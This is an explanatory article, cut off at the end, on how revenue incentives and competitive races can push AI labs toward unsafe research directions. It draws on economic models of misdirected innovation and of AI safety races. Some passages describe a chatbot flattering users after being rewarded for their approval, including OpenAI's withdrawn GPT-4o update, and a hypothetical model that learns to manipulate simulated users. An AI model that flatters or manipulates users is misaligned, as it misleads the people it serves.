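# How commercial incentives can steer AI development toward unsafe directions

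## What a profit-driven research direction is

A small number of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. No lab has enough staff, money and computer chips to try all its ideas, so each must choose which training methods to develop, which products to sell and what kind of system to attempt next. Expected revenue influences those choices, and critics argue that it sometimes leads labs toward systems that hurt users or bystanders when they could have pursued safer work. Much of the criticism concerns chatbots that labs train on their users' approval, companion and sexual chatbots, and agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

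A research direction is a line of development (a training method, a product type or a kind of system) that a lab funds in preference to others. Suppose two teams start from the same model, and one tunes its chatbot so that people come back every day while the other tunes for correct answers. If a user asks how to stop a tap dripping, the second team's ideal reply names the worn washer, explains how to replace it and ends there. The first team would prefer a warmer reply that asks how the rest of the kitchen is coming along and offers to pick the subject up tomorrow. Nothing in that reply has to be false, but over millions of such exchanges the teams end up with different products. By then they have also collected different data and learned to measure different things, which makes it expensive to switch.

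The two aims overlap a good deal, since people return to a tool that gets things right. The choice between them matters when they conflict, as they do when the truth is unwelcome or when the most useful thing a chatbot can do is end the conversation.

A research direction is profit-driven if the lab would have chosen a different one had both promised the same income. Nobody can rerun the decision to check, so judging a real case depends in large part on indirect evidence of the lab's motives.

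### Too fast, or the wrong way

People who object to commercial AI development often make two complaints together, one about its speed and one about its direction, meaning the kind of AI that companies build. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, made both when Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while it acknowledged that capability could outpace safety.

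Concerns about the direction of AI development are different from concerns about its speed. If every lab worked at half its present pace, a chatbot designed to bring users back every day would still arrive, a year or two later, with the same faults. If the lab kept its pace but aimed for correct answers instead, the chatbot would arrive on the original date and give correct answers, which would satisfy someone worried about direction but not someone worried about speed. A pause or a cap on computing power would address the concern about speed, but changing the direction requires a different reward in training or funding for the neglected alternative.

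In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the same prospectus, the blogger thezvi treats speed and direction separately. He reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does, and as having a core business plan of building AI that improves AI. That plan also shows why people conflate complaints about speed with complaints about direction, because automating AI research is a direction whose purpose is speed. A lab in a hurry also has less time to compare directions.

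Any complaint about the direction of AI research assumes that it could go in another direction. If the science allowed only one workable path, people could only argue about the pace. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, holds that the decisions developers, governments and individuals make today will shape where the technology goes.

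### How the labs earn money

Frontier labs have three main sources of income. People pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Businesses pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image data that a model reads or writes. The third source is advertising, which OpenAI began to sell inside ChatGPT in 2026.

The mix differs from lab to lab. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Individual subscribers matter to Anthropic partly because they can bring in business customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes the company describing people who try Claude on their own and then push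 for it at work. OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI can use advertising to make money from the other roughly one billion weekly users, who pay nothing.

In theory, each source of income rewards a lab for something slightly different. A flat subscription earns the same from light and heavy users, so the lab gains when people stay subscribed but loses a little money each time they use the product more. With metered pricing, the lab earns more as customers give the product more work. Advertising income grows with the attention users give the product.

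OpenAI took in $10 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story that relies on one unnamed person. OpenAI declined to comment, and the figure does not come from published, audited accounts. OpenAI is a private company and has put off its stock-market listing until 2027. The listing would compel it to disclose audited accounts, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026).

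Anthropic itself reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter, in an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) summarises. US rules require an auditor's report on the annual accounts in a prospectus but not on the interim quarters, so this figure too is probably unaudited, unlike the $4.59 billion that Anthropic reported for the whole of 2025. The two labs' figures are also not strictly comparable, because the companies have in the past calculated revenue differently. Both labs made an operating loss in the quarter. PYMNTS, relying on press accounts of an investor presentation, puts OpenAI's at $10.9 billion. Financial Express puts Anthropic's at $567 million, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that it followed a profitable spring.

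### From base model to product

Development starts with pretraining. The lab trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues call the result a base model. It has broad knowledge, but the lab has yet to shape it for a particular use. The lab could still develop it into a chatbot designed to encourage daily visits or one designed to give correct answers.

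They differ in the next stage, post-training, which OpenAI described for its own products in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the lab scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each component of the score is a reward signal. OpenAI's considerations include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

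The relative weights matter as much as the signals do. Take a score with only two components and made-up numbers:

score = w × correctness + (1 − w) × liking

A user shows the chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for liking, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the lab gives correctness a weight w of 0.8 and liking the remaining 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If w is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever w is below about 0.56, even if nobody at the lab wants the chatbot to flatter users.

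Bengio and colleagues distinguish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which labs use for tasks that require factual correctness, such as maths and code. Verifiable rewards only work when there is something to check the answer against, and no program can mark advice about a divorce, for example. A lab that rewards human approval for such tasks may have no better signal, so its choice isn't necessarily driven by profit.

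Labs test a candidate model before release. OpenAI's account from May 2025 lists evaluations on standard sets of questions, hands-on trials by expert staff, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares how they respond. In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and usage patterns. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (plausible falsehoods) more to track progress, but it promised in the same account to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch from then on. After release, labs use feedback from users to update the system.

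Revenue can influence this process even if no one mentions it in writing. It can affect which signals developers choose, how they weight them, which tests can block a launch, and what counts as success in an A/B test. A conscientious designer and a sales department can both want users to like the product, so an outsider who sees only the signal cannot tell which of them chose it.

### Four questions for each case

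Because motive and harm are so easy to confuse, each of the directions that critics single out has to face the same four-part test:

1. Did expected revenue drive the choice?
2. Did a safer option exist?
3. What harm does the evidence show?
4. What did the developer know at the time?

Harm alone does not show a profit motive. A university group or a volunteer project could release a model with the same flaw as a company's, and a company can ship a bad product by mistake and lose customers over it. A company's legal form doesn't show whether profit drove a decision either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Because of this duty, we can't assume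 that profit came first in a given decision, though the duty doesn't prove that it came second.

A profit motive alone does not show harm, either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained its models for coding early on, and that much of its recent growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. This research direction has a clear commercial reward, but the revenue figures alone don't show that anyone is worse off. Showing harm takes separate evidence, and that evidence has to specify the kind of harm, because an injury to one user, an average effect across a population and a bad habit that researchers measured in a laboratory support different conclusions.

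The safer option must be one that the lab could have afforded to build at the time and that would have served roughly the same users. If there was no such option, the lab could only choose between building this product and building nothing. Critics could then object that the lab moved too fast, or that nobody should build the product at all, but not that the lab picked the wrong direction.

Whether a lab knew about the danger separates an error from a gamble with other people's welfare. A lab that did not know needs better tests, but these will do little for a lab that knew and went ahead, which needs a different incentive. A fair judgment relies on the information staff had when they made the decision, which is usually less clear than it seems after the harm has come to light.

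The evidence in a case may answer one question clearly and leave another unanswered. For example, strong evidence that a research direction is harmful does not show that profit motivated it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about what happened inside a particular company, and why, ranks roughly in this order, from most to least useful: the company's own account, court filings, press reports citing unnamed staff, simulations, and formal models.

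A company knows its own training process, and readers have most reason to believe its account where it reports something embarrassing. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered people. Its account of the update covers the mechanism and some of the doubts that staff had beforehand. It doesn't mention a revenue motive, but that omission isn't evidence for or against one. A prospectus is somewhat more reliable because investors can sue over material misstatements, though the SEC does not vouch for it, as the cover page of Anthropic's prospectus states. The risk disclosures need particularly careful reading. In Anthropic's, as The New Republic notes, the company concedes that the effects of regular use on mental health are "not yet fully understood". This shows that the company knew harm was possible. It is weak evidence that anyone there knew of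 a specific harm, since companies that go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News.

Court filings include both complaints and internal company records. A complaint gives one side's version, and the lawyer who drafts it has every reason to choose the worst reading of events. The records a company has to hand over include emails, test results and meeting notes that staff wrote for each other, often before anyone thought of suing. These can be better evidence of motive and knowledge than anything the company publishes, but the parties select which ones to put before the court, and a single alarming email may not reflect what the company decided.

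Unnamed staff can reveal a dispute or decision that no official account mentions, but outsiders cannot check who is talking or what the person left out. OpenAI's revenue is a good test of how far to trust such reports. In late September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and The News International described a rise of more than 70% since the start of July. If revenue had grown steadily from about $41 billion a year to $70 billion, OpenAI would have brought in about $14 billion over the quarter, but the unnamed person behind the Bloomberg story put the quarter's revenue at $10 billion. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, which draws on a report in The Guardian, gave $50 billion a year at the end of November and about the same for September. Perhaps the $70 billion included contracts that OpenAI had signed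 but not yet billed, but none of the reports confirms this. Together they establish that revenue is in the tens of billions a year and well above its level of a year before, but they can't support a precise figure. An anonymous claim about why executives made a choice is harder to check than a sum of money.

Simulations are lower on the list only because they provide little evidence about any one company. For instance, researchers might train a model on the approval of simulated users and check whether it learns to manipulate them. If it does, the mechanism works under those conditions, and the researchers can vary the reward to find out what caused the behaviour, which they can't do with court documents. They still wouldn't know how often this happens with real users.

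A formal model is a set of equations about how firms behave. It can show that, given certain assumptions, each firm in a race will take more risk than it would choose on its own, even if every firm sees the danger. The result is only as reliable as those assumptions. Only evidence from a particular lab's records and people can establish whether it was in such a race and took more risk because of it.

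## Why a market can fund the wrong line of research

Economists mostly agree that markets fund too little research. A firm that invents something rarely collects all of the benefit, so it stops investing while further research would still benefit society more than it costs. Governments fill part of the gap with grants and tax credits. Far fewer economists have asked whether firms fund the right research. Those economists worked mainly on energy, medicine and patents, but their reasoning applies to any firm that chooses between projects, including a frontier lab.

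### Unpriced harm and high markups

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models an economy with two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as fossil-fuel and clean energy. The number of scientists is fixed, and each works on whichever technology will earn her more. Either technology can have an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside the transaction that the firm does not count. The technologies can also differ in their markups, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit.

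In this model, the market does too much research on the technology with the greater uncounted harm, because scientists follow profits and this harm does not reduce them. It also does too much research on the technology with the higher markup. If two drugs help patients equally but one can be sold for far more, that drug attracts more scientists without being more useful. A high price also discourages use, which gives society some reason to want more of the expensive technology, but Acemoglu finds that the effect of higher profits outweighs this.

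His formula for the size of the error is:

best mix ÷ market mix = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

The mix is the amount of technology 2 relative to technology 1. For each technology, μ is the markup and τ is the external harm, scaled by the technology's share of output. The elasticity σ measures how easily the economy can swap one technology for the other, and δ is path dependence, or how much past progress in a technology makes further progress in it easier.

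Suppose the markups are equal, technology 1 is harmless and technology 2 has a τ of 0.07. The bracket is then 0.93. With the values that Acemoglu estimates for automation (σ of 1.69 and δ of 0.23), the exponent is about 2.8, and the result is 0.82. So with a harm of 7%, society would want the ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 to be 18% lower than the market makes it. The formula only holds while δσ is below 1. Above that, an early lead reinforces itself until all the research goes into one technology, which may not be the better one.

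Acemoglu also lists causes he doesn't try to measure, including fashions among researchers and failures to coordinate on a better technology. He suspects that fashion matters in AI. Many researchers regard matching human performance as the great prize, and he thinks this draws them toward automation and away from tools that would make workers more productive.

### Racing to the easy project

In *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017), unlike in Acemoglu's model, it matters a great deal which firm finishes first. The paper assumes that firms can move researchers between projects at no cost and that two firms on the same project do not duplicate each other's work. The best plan is then to put everyone on the most valuable project, finish it and move to the next. Firms depart from that plan partly because they race to make easy discoveries that are worth less.

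An invented example shows how the race works. Two firms each choose between an easy project worth 10 to whoever completes it and a hard one worth 13. The easy project has a success rate of 1 a year and the hard one 0.5, so a firm working alone would wait one year on average for the first and two for the second. (Such a rate is called a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.) The first success takes the whole prize and ends the race, and firms discount future income at a rate of 0.1 a year. A firm's expected payoff is then:

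payoff = own rate × value ÷ (sum of both firms' rates + 0.1)

A faster rival increases the denominator and lowers the firm's payoff, because the rival is more likely to finish first. The table shows one firm's payoff for each choice, and its last row adds a charge for damage.

| The firm's project | Rival on the hard project | Rival on the easy project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 5.91 | 4.06 |
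| Easy | 6.25 | 4.76 |
| Easy, with a charge of 4 | 3.75 | 2.86 |

With no charge, each firm earns more from the easy project whatever its rival does, so both choose it and earn 4.76 each. They would earn 5.91 each if both worked on the hard project. A firm with no rival would choose the hard project, earning 10.83 rather than 9.09, so rivalry alone changes the decision. The incentive to abandon the hard project grows with the number of rivals. A firm that switches to the easy project while all its rivals stay on the hard one gains 6% when there are two firms and 40% when there are ten.

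Suppose the easy project also does 4 units of damage to outsiders when it succeeds. Its value to society falls to 6, less than half that of the hard project, but the firms' payoffs don't change, so both still choose it. They switch only if someone charges them for the damage. If the winner has to pay the full 4, the hard project becomes the better choice in both cases, with a payoff of 5.91 against 3.75 in the first and 4.06 against 2.86 in the second.

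With these numbers, a charge of about 1.5 would be enough. A firm that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would carry on as before, so the effect of liability depends heavily on how much of the damage developers have to pay for in practice. The damage problem can also arise without a race. If the easy project were worth 12 instead of 10, even a firm with no rivals would ignore the damage and choose it, by 10.91 to 10.83.

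The other distortion in Bryan and Lemus comes from appropriability, the share of an invention's total value that the inventing firm can collect as profit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab could develop a test for deceptive models worth 100 to the industry and the public, but would keep only 5 because rivals would copy it. If it could instead develop a subscription feature worth 30 and keep 20, it would fund the feature. Appropriability can also push firms toward difficult inventions if they can keep more of the value from those, so the theory doesn't predict that markets always favor quick and easy work.

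Misdirected research is hard to correct because patents and prizes reward inventions that exist, while a government trying to change the direction of research would have to know what the projects nobody pursued would have been worth. According to a version of the abstract reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), common policies such as patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy at all.

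### Crowding into the best problems

Even if inventors collected the full social value of their work and did no damage, they could still work on the wrong problems. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models this case with a fixed number of researchers who know what each problem is worth. Researchers who pick the same problem are equally likely to solve it first, and each additional researcher raises the chance of a solution by less than the one before.

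In the simplest case, two researchers choose between two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. If the first researcher is already on the better problem, the second adds 0.375 in expected value by joining her (the extra 1/8 chance times 3). The second would add the same 0.375 by working on the lesser problem, so society has no reason to prefer either choice. But the second researcher strongly prefers the better problem, because she can expect to earn 0.75 there and only 0.375 on the other. Half of that 0.75 comes out of the first researcher's expected winnings.

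If the researchers get a second period to work on whatever remains unsolved, splitting up in the first period is better for society. It yields 2.55 in total, compared with 2.50 for crowding, because a good problem that nobody solves in the first period can still be solved in the second. Each researcher still does better by crowding. The difference between the totals is tiny here, but in a larger version with many problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could be worth up to about 20% more than the market's. They expect larger losses once researchers can move between problems at a cost, since each discovery forces those who lost the race to start again on another problem.

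Hopenhayn and Squintani disagree with Bryan and Lemus about whether too many researchers can work on the most valuable line. Bryan and Lemus assume that rivals never duplicate each other's work, in which case everyone should work on that line. If rivals do duplicate work, some of them should work on other lines. Hopenhayn and Squintani observe that competitors often have to work through the same intermediate steps, each keeping its results secret. Frontier labs that train similar models without sharing their results seem closer to this description. In both analyses, though, when problems are equally valuable, too many researchers work on the ones that are quickest to solve.

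### Evidence from other industries

In all of these models, research follows expected revenue, and there is good evidence that it does in medicine. Acemoglu reviews work by Amy Finkelstein, who found that clinical trials of certain vaccines became 2.5 times as likely after US policy changes enlarged the market for them. In his own work with Joshua Linn, a 1% larger market was associated with 4% more new non-generic drugs. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that cancer research leaned strongly toward late-stage treatments, which a fixed patent term gives firms more reason to develop than early treatments or prevention.

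None of this shows how far the market's mix is from the best one. Acemoglu estimates that by combining data on how inventors respond to incentives with outside figures for markups and harm:

| Field | What gets too much research | Best mix ÷ market mix | Welfare loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation | Automation, over tools for workers | 0.79 to 0.82 | About 1% |
| Health care | Cures, over prevention | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5% to 6% of health care consumption |
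| Energy | Fossil-fuel technology, over clean | 0.44 to 0.57 | 2% to 3% |

He studied automation using patents from 66 countries whose workforces were ageing at different speeds, since a shortage of workers raises demand for robots. He counts the pay that workers lose when a machine replaces them as the harm, and assumes this loss is 15%. If only half of workers would lose that much, the ratio rises to 0.91 and the welfare loss falls to 0.2%. Running the same regression in other ways gives a ratio as low as 0.34.

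The health care figures come from markups, which he puts at 170% for firms that make cures and 46% for firms in prevention. No suitable data separated medical research on cures from research on prevention, so he used articles on 279 diseases to estimate how researchers respond to incentives. When he compared the health gained per dollar from 71 new technologies instead of using markups, the ratio was about 0.6 and the welfare loss was 17% to 18%.

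For energy, Acemoglu used patents from 3,412 firms in the car industry, and the result depends almost entirely on whose climate losses are counted. The figures in the table include only damage to the United States, at about $26 a ton of carbon dioxide. At the worldwide figure of $185 a ton, the best mix for society would include almost no new fossil-fuel technology. Acemoglu calls all of these estimates suggestive, which seems right. The error has the same direction in every field, but its size depends heavily on inputs that he had to take from other sources.

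The Covid-19 pandemic allowed a more direct test of racing. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) starts from the idea that a field attracts more firms when it becomes more lucrative, and that each firm then cares more about being first. An earlier working paper, *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020), has a simpler version. One invention takes a year and a lesser one is available at once, and whichever comes first makes the other worthless. If N firms all work on the slow invention, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so they will stay on it only if its discounted value is more than N times that of the quick one.

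The 2020 paper covers 352 projects from the first six months of the pandemic, before large government subsidies could affect firms' choices between vaccines, which are more valuable but slower to develop, and other treatments. Vaccines made up 46% of projects begun before 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19% of those begun afterwards. The share fell because firms started many more projects on other treatments, while the rate of new vaccine projects stayed about the same. Inexperienced newcomers explain only part of the drop, since the share choosing vaccines also fell from 76% to 51% among firms with relevant experience.

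The world needed treatments too, so a falling share isn't proof of a mistake. Bryan and colleagues estimated the best allocation by inferring the value of a vaccine from the fact that some firms pursued one despite heavy competition, then calculating how a planner would have assigned the firms. The planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds (as opposed to existing drugs tried against Covid-19).

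Racing accounts for less of the 74% gap than the theory might suggest. They write that "10.2 percent remains" if firms collect the full social value of their inventions. That could mean 10.2 percentage points or a tenth of the gap, but either way, most of the gap exists because firms don't collect that full value. The racing estimate also looks fragile, since the comparable figure in the 2020 version was 3.4%, or about three firms. The 77% total in that version depended on a rule of thumb that a medical invention is worth 2.7 times what its inventor earns from it.

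### How well the models fit AI labs

The assumption about unpriced harm fits the evidence best. The *International AI Safety Report* documents people using AI to produce scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, and the victims are mostly not the customers who pay the developer. Labs bear some of the harm too, because misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, so a lab that spends heavily on them may bear a cost that a rival can avoid. Acemoglu is one of the report's senior advisers, so the report isn't wholly independent support for his view.

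Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. In the two-project example, a regulator would have to set the charge before anyone knew whether the damage was 4 or 0.4. Even for the well-documented crimes, Bengio and colleagues find limited systematic data on how common and severe they are.

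Harm to users is less clearly an externality. Someone who pays for a chatbot that flatters her is a party to the transaction and can cancel. If she keeps paying because she hasn't noticed the harm, the price is wrong because she has misjudged the product, and better information might help her as much as a charge on the developer would. But if her employer chose the chatbot, the harm falls on her and the buyer may not take it into account.

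The assumption that the winner takes everything fits AI badly, at least for today's products, since OpenAI and Anthropic each took in billions of dollars in the same quarter. If the losing firm in the two-project example can finish its own project and still collect more than about 29% of that project's value, the hard project is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and the racing distortion disappears. The number of competitors also suggests a weaker distortion, because only a handful of companies can build frontier models, whereas hundreds of firms entered Covid-19 research.

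But labs act on their expectations, and a lab may expect a much larger prize for being first to some future capability than for being first with a chatbot. If it believes an early lead would be permanent, it will behave like the firms in the original example even while its rivals prosper. Winning the prize in that example also carries no risk of disaster, a risk that other models of AI races include.

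Labs do not fully meet the models' remaining assumptions either. The models assume that firms know what each project is worth and how long it will take, but no lab knows this. Bryan and Lemus also let researchers switch projects for free, whereas switching is expensive for a lab. However, a chatbot tuned for daily visits can share its base model with one tuned for correct answers, so progress on one helps the other, which makes it harder for an early lead to lock everyone in. The models also assume that firms maximise profit, but Anthropic, for one, has a legal duty to weigh other things.

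There seems to be no estimate for AI research like the ones Acemoglu made for energy and medicine. In 2023 he listed it as a question for future work, along with whether the bias he suspects exists. An estimate would need a count of research effort in each direction over time, but labs don't publish how many people or chips they assign to each. The Covid-19 study was possible because a commercial database lists drug companies' projects. An estimate for AI would also need an outside event that made one direction more profitable than another, as petrol prices did for clean cars, and a figure for the harm each direction causes. Finally, someone would have to value the projects that labs turned down. Bryan and colleagues could infer the value of a vaccine because some firms chose to work on one, but that method fails for a direction that no lab has chosen.

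## Why a lab that sees the danger keeps going

At the World Economic Forum's January 2026 meeting in Davos, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined it. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared with him at a separate session. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing that a slower pace would be "better for the world" but adding that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

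Transformer describes Hassabis and Amodei as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but the problem they described is milder. They said they would want to stop if the others did, and a lab in that position will keep a promise to stop as long as it trusts its rivals to keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless unless someone can punish whoever breaks it. Labs that only need reassurance might manage without penalties if they had a reliable way to see what their rivals were doing.

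We can't tell from the remarks alone which problem the labs face, because a lab risks nothing by offering to stop if everyone else does when nobody expects that to happen. Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races, which at least show which conditions lead to each problem.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) gives the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s; otherwise it works.

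A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the one case in n that it wins (n being the number of teams). Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

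s = μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), two teams take every precaution, while five teams run a 60% risk. The teams understand the danger perfectly in all these cases. Those that accept some risk do so because more caution would raise their chance of losing.

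More information increases the risk. If the two teams in the first example learn their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate. The chance is also 67% if they learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind could lose its lead by being too cautious.

### Racing for a prize not worth having

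Teams in that model never get a payoff below zero, so they never have reason to wish nobody had built the AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that can end up worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of those resources to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

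In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a firm may as well compete and hope to win, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it competed.

In a hypothetical race to build AGI, two labs are equally likely to win. A safe win is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser. A catastrophe is worth −20 to each lab, and its probability is 40% whoever wins. The expected value of winning is therefore 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so both labs would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one lab quits alone, its rival wins, and the lab that quit expects 0.4 × −20, or −8. If it stays, it has an even chance of −2 or −8, which averages −5, so it stays.

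The expected loss of 8 from a catastrophe appears on both sides of that comparison, so it cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centres its argument on this cancellation. It also assumes that the first to reach AGI gains decisive military and economic dominance, a far larger prize than any in today's AI market.

The cancellation depends on the risk staying at 40% after one lab leaves. If the remaining lab, with no competitor, took enough care to bring the risk below 25%, the first lab would do better to quit. The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on the belief that a rival would do the same work anyway, and just as dangerously. That belief is more plausible with ten labs than with two, because one lab leaving a group of ten changes little. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that a race with fewer firms is safer.

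They also find that a firm can sometimes improve matters by committing to go slowly and spend more on safety. If its rivals are convinced, they slow down too. Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, since each can put more into both speed and safety. Some executives call for regulation, and Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to keep pace with rivals. The Davos remarks would therefore make sense even from a lab that cared only about its own profits.

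### When two firms would stop

In the models so far, each firm chooses its level of caution once and cannot react to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that can react to each other as they develop their technology. Each can stop for good at any moment. The danger comes from developing new technology, so a firm that has stopped can keep earning money from what it has built without adding to the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' income.

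A firm keeps developing AI as long as further work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the hazard rate, the chance that the work wipes them out. If another month of work would permanently raise profits by 5% and has a 3% chance of wiping them out, the firm does the work. If the chance is 6%, it would rather stop, provided its rival doesn't pull ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a contest for market share. Taking their unit of time as a year, a firm's potential income grows by 30% a year as its technology improves, and edging ahead of an equally advanced rival adds a further 50% a year through market share. The hazard rate starts at 20% a year and itself grows by 40% a year. Their formulas then give these stopping points:

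| Situation | Hazard rate at which development stops | Years until then | Chance of disaster by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms choose one stopping date together | 30% a year | 1.0 | 22% |
| One firm develops and its rival never starts | 43% a year | 1.9 | 44% |
| The firms are level, and each hopes to pull ahead | 80% a year | 3.5 | 78% |

If the firms decided together, they would stop when the hazard rate reached 30%, because neither gains market share when both advance. Without an agreement, the more advanced firm always ends up between the second and third rows. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for these numbers, both firms continue until the hazard rate reaches 80%.

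While the hazard rate is between 30% and 80%, the firms are in a true prisoner's dilemma: both would gain from a joint stop, but each would carry on if the other stopped. Above 80%, each wants to stop as long as the other does, which is the position Hassabis and Amodei described. If each can see what the other is doing, the race ends at that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. By then, though, they have run a 78% risk, which a joint decision would have limited to 22%.

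Labs can't watch each other so closely. If a firm stops and its rival doesn't find out for a while, the firm loses customers and the danger keeps growing. Fudenberg and Koh study this delay in a second example, where the hazard rate is so high (100% a year, or a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months) that both firms would like to stop immediately. If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes.

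The limit is as long as fifteen years because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much to each firm as racing on, so even a small chance that the news arrives before the disaster justifies stopping. With faster news, each firm is tempted to let the other stop first and pick up some of its customers in the meantime, but this delays the end of the race only briefly.

Distrust can prevent a stop even when news travels reasonably fast. Suppose, in the same example, that news takes two years on average and each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. If the firms think there is less than about a 9% chance that a rival is willing to stop, they always race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, two willing firms are unlikely to race forever, and this becomes less likely the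 more they trust each other.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, either. If trust is at 8%, the firms can agree to stop on a fixed date as long as news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. With a shorter delay, each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement fails. Stopping first and waiting for the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months.

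These thresholds come from an example in which racing means almost certain ruin and both firms know it. In that example, a firm could be 80% sure that its rival was reckless and still do well to stop. But real labs disagree about the hazard rate, and nobody can measure it. A lab that puts it at 2% a year will carry on long after a lab that puts it at 50% would have stopped, however well each can observe the other.

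### Three labs and a common rule

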